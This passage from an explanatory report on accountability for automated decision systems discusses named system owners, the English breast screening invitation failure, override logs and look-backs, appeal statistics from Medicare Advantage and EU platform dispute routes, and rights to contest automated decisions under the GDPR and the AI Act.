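The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A requirement like this addresses shortages such as US Bank's lack of investigators. But the code concerns large-scale risks from the models and the companies that develop them. A benefits agency that builds a fraud detector on such a model still needs an owner of its own.

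### Does naming an owner reduce errors?

The case for named owners in these schemes rests more on argument and experience than on measured results. The American supervisors cite their own experience and feedback from banks, but give no figures showing that named owners reduce errors. The English screening programme that went wrong had no owner, but this does not show that an owner would have prevented the failure.

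Wales and Scotland offer a rough comparison. In Wales, a single organisation runs the screening programme and its invitation systems, and the Independent Breast Screening Review describes no similar failure there. But Wales had neither the 2013 specification nor the trial, so its simpler management may not be the reason. In Scotland, one national body is responsible for commissioning the programme and managing its performance, but an audit after the English announcement found 1,762 women who had missed their final invitation because of repeated delays.

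A named person can also make the wrong decision. In 2009 the company that maintained the English software questioned which date to use to work out women's ages for the trial. The government's product owner told the company to keep the existing date, even though units were known to enter it differently. As a result, the software later excluded a small number of women aged 69.

The closest experimental evidence is Cymek's finding that people who shared a monitoring task did better when they expected individual feedback, but monitoring a simulated machine is very different from being responsible for a public service. A direct test would be to name owners at randomly chosen offices and compare how long planted faults last there and at the other offices.

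### From one override to a repair

Suppose the benefits agency's officers keep overriding flags about people who received back pay, which is money their employer owed them for earlier weeks. The example and its figures are invented.

1. **Log the override with a reason.** The officer closes the flag, selects "pay covers an earlier period" from a short list and adds a sentence. The list makes reasons easy to count, while the sentence can reveal a cause that nobody has put on the list.
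2. **Group the overrides by cause.** In one month the owner finds 90 with this reason. Of those, 80 involve employers that use the same payroll software, although it handles only a fifth of claimants' pay.
3. **Trace the fault.** A technician follows several cases back to the original pay records. Since an update on 3 March, the agency's system has treated all back pay from that software as wages for the week in which it arrived.
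4. **Fix it and test the fix.** The owner pauses flags that rely on these records. The technician corrects the import and reruns the 80 wrong cases, along with 200 correct flags that should stay unchanged.
5. **Find past cases.** The agency searches every flag since 3 March and finds 300 with the fault. Officers overrode 80 of them and accepted the other 220.
6. **Tell those affected.** The agency corrects the 220 claimants' records and payments and explains what happened. It also informs any employer or investigator who received the false information.
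7. **Report the fault.** The owner tells the system's provider, because other agencies may have the same problem, and the regulator where the law requires it.

The fifth step matters most to the people harmed. The agency found the fault through the override log, but the log lists mainly people an officer had already protected. The people harmed are among the 220 whose flags nobody questioned. The search should start from the date the fault began, not the date somebody noticed it, and should happen quickly because false records can spread into other files.

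An override can also be a mistake. The OCC guidance advised banks to track both the reasons for overrides and how well they turned out. According to the guidance, a model often needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results. If the agency checks 100 overrides and finds that 85 were right, the model probably has a fault. If only 30 were right, the officers may need better information or training.

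The fourth step can fail without anyone noticing. An internal review by Public Health England found that attempts to correct the mismatch in the screening programme had failed. A fix therefore needs a later check on new cases as well as a test on old ones.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report some problems. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the other parties, including the authorities.

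### Why the screening estimates kept changing

The screening programme's look-back went badly wrong, mainly because officials started counting before they established what had happened. The table combines figures from the Independent Breast Screening Review and the National Audit Office (2019).

| When in 2018 | Women thought to have missed an invitation | What the number meant |
|---|---|---|
| March | 206,000 | An estimate from about 30 percent of screening centres |
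| 2 May | 450,000 | The highest possible figure, which included women who had moved or died |
| June | 174,000 or 195,565 (accounts differ) | A revised estimate from newer data |
| Later | 122,000 | The list after officials removed 74,000 women who did not belong on it |
| December | About 5,000 | Women whom units should have invited even under the older practice |

The last drop came from a change of definition rather than better data. The other 117,000 women on the list of 122,000 had received their final invitation in the year they turned 68, when the software was designed to send it. They had missed an invitation only if the 2013 specification was the rule. Officials had assumed it was, and had applied it to women due for screening as far back as 2009, four years before it was written.

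The Independent Breast Screening Review estimated that about 55,000 of the 117,000 could not have expected an invitation under the new rule, because their turn would have come before the rule existed. That leaves about 62,000 whose claim depends on the specification's status. The review added the 55,000 to the 74,000 who did not belong on the list, and concluded that officials had wrongly alarmed 129,000 of the roughly 196,000 women they contacted, or about 65 percent.

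The trial's researchers and one of Public Health England's own quality specialists warned officials there early on that the software matched the way the programme had been set up. Public Health England instead followed its in-house lawyers' advice to apply the specification, but the lawyers did not have all the facts.

A small manual check could have helped too. Even by the officials' later criteria, 38 percent of the women they wrote to did not belong on the list, so a random sample of 20 would have contained about seven or eight of them. But the checker would have needed to know how units invited women, because anyone who relied on the specification alone would have repeated the larger mistake.

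The health secretary chose the highest estimate so that no woman would be left out. When a delay could mean a later cancer diagnosis, contacting too many people is better than contacting too few. But the letters also caused distress. Of the 2,496 women who answered a survey, many felt let down, anxious or angry when they learned they had not been invited, though about a fifth were not concerned. Only about 2 percent of the women surveyed replied, so these answers may not be typical.

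The response was slow, and the announcement was still inaccurate. Public Health England declared a national incident on 13 January, but ministers did not hear of it until 15 March, and screening units learned of it on 2 May, the day of the announcement. The units then had to answer worried callers before they knew how many extra screenings to arrange.

The government still had to decide which rule was right. In a March 2019 ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2019), it kept the upper age limit at 70 years and 364 days for the time being, which made that limit official policy even though nobody could trace its earlier approval.

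### Scapegoats and bottlenecks

The strongest reason to hesitate about naming a single owner is that the organisation may dismiss that person after a failure and leave the system unchanged, making the owner another moral crumple zone. Fear of blame could also make an owner slow to order a look-back that might expose their own mistake.

It makes more sense to give an owner enough power, and record the limits of that power, than to leave the role empty. The Independent Breast Screening Review blamed no individual for the screening confusion, which was probably fair, but without an owner, nobody could say what the programme was supposed to deliver. If an owner asks for ten more reviewers and an executive refuses, the record should contain the request, the refusal and the executive's name. US Bank's minutes contained no such record of its staff shortage.

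Like the owner, independent control staff or auditors should be able to order a look-back, particularly where the owner's department profits from the system. The old American guidance and the EU code both separate ownership from independent checking.

Whether an owner becomes a bottleneck depends mostly on which decisions only the owner can make. Someone who works 40 hours a week is absent for more than three-quarters of the week, so a fault is likely to begin while they are away. If only the owner could stop the system, it might run all weekend. Knight Capital's faulty router did its damage in less than an hour. Any trained person on duty should therefore be able to pause a dangerous system, while the owner decides when to restart it. A false alarm then causes a short interruption, which may still be serious in a hospital or a payment system, so staff there need a manual procedure to use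 during the pause.

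## Dispute routes for staff and for the people affected

A system's owner can find faults by reading complaints, but people complain only if they know about a decision and how to challenge it. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. In 2024 its insurers refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed. These figures don't show how many of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals were wrong.

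### What a dispute route needs

A dispute route is a defined way to challenge an output, or a decision that relies on it, and have somebody decide again. Suppose the benefits agency concludes from a flag that a claimant has hidden earnings, and plans to cut their payment by £60 a week. A complete route would work like this:

1. The agency tells the claimant about the decision and says that software flagged the case. If a letter or email gets no reply, staff try another way of reaching them.
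2. It gives reasons that the claimant can check, such as "Your employer reported £310 for the week of 4 May, and you declared £250."
3. The claimant can explain what happened and send evidence, such as a payslip, online, by post or by phone.
4. An officer who did not make the original decision reviews the case. This officer sees the original records and can reverse the decision without asking permission.
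5. The officer decides within 15 working days. If the agency misses the deadline, the claimant wins by default.
6. The payment stays at its old level until the review is over.
7. The officer reports the result and the cause of any mistake to the system's owner, who can order a look-back.

Each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose the agency wrongly accuses 100 claimants. The notice reaches 80 of them, 40 understand the reasons well enough to spot the mistake, 20 appeal, 15 find the right evidence, and reviewers reverse 12 of the decisions. Perfect reviewers would reverse only three more decisions. If clearer letters let all 80 spot the mistake, and the later steps worked as well as before, reversals would double to 24.

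The rule for the sixth step should vary by setting, depending, as with unanswered flags, on which mistake would do more harm. A benefit can usually continue during a dispute, but a social media post that calls for an attack should stay down while the platform reviews it.

### How staff can challenge a rule

An officer can override a single flag, but the rule that produced it stays in place. Staff sometimes notice a bad rule long before their managers act on it. A US Bank employee reported that many alerts just below the cut-off should have been reported to the authorities, and the bank later stopped the tests that had revealed this. Staff at an English breast screening unit questioned the software's age limit, but their question went to a supplier that could not change the policy. Neither organisation required anyone to investigate the concern and answer it.

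Suppose a benefits officer thinks the £50 threshold for undeclared pay is too low because it catches people whose employers refund their travel costs along with their wages. The officer sends the owner a short note with a dozen case numbers. The owner has 10 working days to change the threshold, order a test or reject the idea in writing. If the owner rejects it or doesn't answer, the note goes to the agency's independent control staff, who can order the test themselves.

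The test could rerun last month's flags with a threshold of £75 instead of £50. If the £50 threshold produced 1,000 flags, 300 of them correct, and the £75 threshold would have produced 640, 280 of them correct, the change would spare 340 people a needless enquiry and miss 20 real cases. The owner may still decide to keep the £50 threshold, but would have to explain why catching those 20 cases justifies 340 needless enquiries.

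Staff also need protection from penalties subtler than dismissal. Time spent on a challenge should count as work, and the manager who sets an officer's targets should not judge that officer's challenge. The agency can check whether this protection works by comparing the appraisals of staff who raised challenges with those of similar colleagues who did not. Anonymous notes protect staff more, but the owner may then be unable to ask which cases the officer meant.

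EU whistleblower law bans retaliation and generally requires employers with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. But it covers breaches of certain EU laws, and a badly chosen threshold in an AI system may not break any law. An employer could still apply the same deadlines to challenges that the whistleblower law doesn't cover.

### Why appeals leave most errors in place

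Suppose an agency makes 1,000 adverse decisions, 100 of them wrong, and 10 of the 100 people wronged appeal. Even a perfect appeal system would correct only those 10 decisions. Hiring better reviewers would not help with the other 90, because those cases never reach them.

People often treat the reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, as a measure of how bad the original decisions were. It also depends on who appeals. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, w the share of wronged people who appeal, and r the share of correctly treated people who appeal. If reviewers make no mistakes, then:

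reversal rate = (e × w) ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

The table applies this to three invented agencies that each make 1,000 adverse decisions.

| Agency | Wrong decisions | Appeals by wronged people | Appeals by others | Reversal rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors, and almost only strong cases appealed | 100 | 10 | 2 | 83% | 90 |
| Mostly bad decisions | 800 | 80 | 16 | 83% | 720 |
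| Few errors, and appeals are easy | 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 40 |

An agency that reverses 83 percent of appealed decisions could be getting 10 percent of all its decisions wrong, or 80 percent. The agency with the lowest reversal rate corrects the largest share of its errors, because its appeals are easy enough that people with doubtful cases try them. An agency could also lower its reversal rate to look good, by encouraging hopeless appeals or refusing to reverse its mistakes.

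#### Who does not appeal

Some people never learn that there was a decision to challenge. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software ranked them. Others know about the decision but don't know about the appeal process. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, from a company that sells administrative services to healthcare providers, mentions a KFF survey in which many insured people did not know how to file an appeal, and suggests that the process may also intimidate people. The people who most need a correction may be the least likely to ask for one, because illness, poor literacy, an unfamiliar language and a lack of free time probably make appeals rarer.

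Giving up can also be sensible. Suppose a claimant could recover £120 and has a 70 percent chance of winning, but would lose £90 in wages gathering evidence and attending a hearing. The expected recovery is £84, less than the lost wages, so the appeal isn't worthwhile even though the claimant is probably right. If the same fault affects 5,000 people, they lose £600,000 between them, and the agency may receive hardly any appeals. Appeals are therefore particularly unlikely to reveal small losses spread over many people.

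### Medicare Advantage appeals

The American insurers reversed roughly 380,000 refusals on appeal in 2024. If all the unappealed refusals were right, about 9 percent of all refusals were wrong. If the unappealed ones were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share was 81 percent, or 3.3 million refusals. The true share is probably between these, since patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win.

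An insurer may reverse a refusal without having misjudged the evidence it had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. A clearer request form, rather than a better algorithm, would prevent such refusals. Whatever the reason for the refusal, the patient may have waited longer for care.

Appeal rates and outcomes also vary by insurer. People appealed 19.9 percent of refusals at CVS Health and 1.6 percent at Kaiser. Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51 percent. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle many disagreements before anyone files a formal request.

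New federal rules required insurers to post their 2025 prior authorization figures on their websites by 31 March 2026, the first such deadline. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals. This does not establish that the rate fell from 80.7 percent, because the new figure covers only standard, non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, which have 69 percent of enrolment. Insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received, so the latest share of refusals appealed is still 11.5 percent, from 2024.

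The same analysis found lower reversal rates of 47 percent in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must automatically send a case to an independent reviewer if they uphold their own refusal. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to take more care over the first appeal. The markets differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the cause, but automatic referral does spare patients from having to file a second appeal while they are ill.

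None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not, so they can't show whether algorithms lead insurers to refuse necessary care, as lawsuits allege. KFF thinks the typical response time of about one day partly reflects the growing use of technology, including AI, but a fast decision may be right or wrong. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of such technology. To judge the technology's effect, researchers would also need to compare similar requests that staff handled with and without it, and check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

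### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform about its decisions on their content or account. Users challenged 165 million decisions in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30 percent), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

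Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the complaints that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, at least in part, in 39.1 percent of them. The reversal rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube and 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without giving their outcomes.

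The platforms reported these numbers themselves, so they should be read with caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems, including gaps, delays and inconsistencies, in the data of all eight large social media platforms it examined. Those eight reported 630 million moderation actions in the same half-year. Maynard's total therefore amounts to at most about 7 complaints for every 100 actions, although the two counts cover different sets of services. As with the insurers, the platforms' reversal rates cover only the small share of decisions that people chose to dispute.

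#### Whether a person must read each complaint

Article 20(6) of the DSA, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A 2024 article on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that this may allow staff to supervise without examining every complaint. On that reading, software could propose most of the answers while people check samples.

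The wording about supervision supports this looser reading, but the ban on relying solely on automation counts against it, because a complaint that no person has looked at seems to have been answered solely by automation. The looser reading would also weaken the rule where it matters most, since the same kind of software could make a mistake and then reject the complaint about it.

Verfassungsblog warns that human review of every complaint could require an enormous amount of labour. At two minutes each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 1.5 million hours, or six months' work for 1,500 people reviewing for 1,000 hours each. At ten minutes each, they would take about 7,500 people. Employing 1,500 reviewers looks affordable if some of the world's largest companies share the cost, but two minutes may be too short for a complaint that depends on context or on an unfamiliar language.

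A person reviewing an appeal also needs information beyond the original post. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence, RTÉ reported. If that is right, a reviewer there would have nothing new to consider and could easily repeat the first mistake.

The law lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who often file obviously unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, 1.5 million of them by YouTube. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that many of its users file unfounded complaints, or that it rejects too many valid ones. An outside check of a random sample of those complaints would help show which.

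#### Independent dispute bodies

A user whose complaint is rejected by a platform can take the dispute to an independent body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Maynard counted about 15,000 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. The certified bodies decided 85.5 percent of the completed disputes against the platform.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that users' success rate in disputes can be a misleading measure of platforms' judgement. The centre, a dispute body, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72 percent of them, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Where the centre's staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Including the defaults would raise the users' success rate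 to 88 percent.

A default decision against a platform penalises it for withholding material, but the user still doesn't learn whether the original decision was right. This problem is worst for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in only 35 percent of those.

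Winning may not change anything either, because the dispute bodies' decisions are not binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok ended up treating content as the Berlin dispute body User Rights had recommended close to 90 percent of the time, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so about 13 percent of the time. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them have an interest in the system's growth. The figures are hard to check because other dispute bodies often cannot find out what platforms did.

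This route is even less useful because it is slow and little known. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which is too long for a post about an election the following week. Its forms are available in seven of the EU's 24 official languages. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) says platforms were keeping such bodies "Europe's best-kept secret", although platforms must tell users that they exist.

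The decisions can still help people who never appeal. In disputes about reported hate speech that platforms had left online, the centre disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of 1,433 cases (70 percent). Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use such patterns to adjust their automated thresholds and retrain moderators. The cases are not a random sample, so this is not the platforms' general error rate, but a thousand similar mistakes give an owner good reason to look for more.

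### Rights to contest and to an explanation

Outside the platforms, people's rights depend on where they live and on how much of the decision a machine made. The main European rules are Article 22(3) of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act. Britain replaced its version of the GDPR rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and California's privacy regulator has issued regulations on automated decisions.

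| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, made under the exceptions for contracts or explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision |
| UK 2025 Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it |
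| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer bases on most of the high-risk systems the Act lists by use | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| California regulations | Significant decisions in which technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Notice, information about how the technology was used, and a right to opt out, with exceptions |

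The GDPR allows solely automated decisions of this kind only as exceptions. The British reform permits most of them if the organisation provides the safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. British organisations can therefore automate more decisions, and more people will have to rely on the right to contest them.

California allows a business to offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out from automated decision-making if the reviewer has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Colorado's 2024 AI law included a right to appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, lawmakers postponed the law to 30 June 2026 and kept debating how to replace it, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to people's current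 rights there.

#### When Article 86 applies

It is unclear whether the AI Act's right to an explanation, set out in Article 86, already applies. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the main duties for uses such as hiring to December 2027. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were neither postponed nor already in force apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended law, does not list Article 86 among the changes. This suggests that the right already applies, but the guide is only a summary, and a deployer might argue that nobody can use a right about high-risk systems before the rules on those systems apply.

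Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for that duty. Until it ends, people may have a right to an explanation of AI's role in a decision but no right under the Act to be told that AI played a role.

#### The gap when a human decides

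Adding a human to a decision can reduce the rights of the person affected. If an officer genuinely considers the evidence, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not apply. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed this gap for scores that a lender draws on strongly. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes part, but it gives only a right to an explanation. To get the decision changed, the person needs another route, such as the benefit agency's ordinary appeal or a discrimination claim.

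An explanation can still make that other route usable. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR entitles people to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may help. For example, someone who learns that they were refused because of a missed payment in 2023 can check whether they missed it.

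### Making harmed people find the errors

Critics can fairly object that a dispute route leaves the organisation's quality control to the people it has harmed. In the example with 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, if each of the 10 successful appellants spent six hours on the appeal, they did 60 hours of unpaid work to get 10 errors corrected. In the same 60 hours, staff could check 180 randomly chosen decisions at 20 minutes each and come across about 18 errors, including some that affected people who would never appeal.

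The objection is weaker where the file is wrong. Staff who reread the London patient's record would have found a diagnosis of diabetes, which only the patient or a new test could contradict. A checker would have to phone some of the people in the sample, which takes longer than rereading their files. Closing the dispute route would also leave the 10 appellants without a remedy while the organisation decided whether to look for its mistakes.

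The objection is a good reason not to rely on appeals as the main way of finding errors, but it doesn't justify abolishing them. It also supports moving as much of the work of appealing as possible to the organisation. Automatic referral in Medicare Advantage does this for one step. Under the DSA, platforms pay for the independent bodies, which gives them a financial reason to make fewer bad decisions. Eder and colleagues report that in 35.8 percent of the cases User Rights completed, the platform corrected its decision early, once User Rights had passed on the complaint. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another, so some platforms could probably correct many more mistakes before a dispute begins.

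A successful appeal should also trigger a search for other people in the same position. If the 10 reversed decisions in the example had the same cause as 60 of the remaining 90 errors, the search would raise corrections from 10 to 70 without further appeals.
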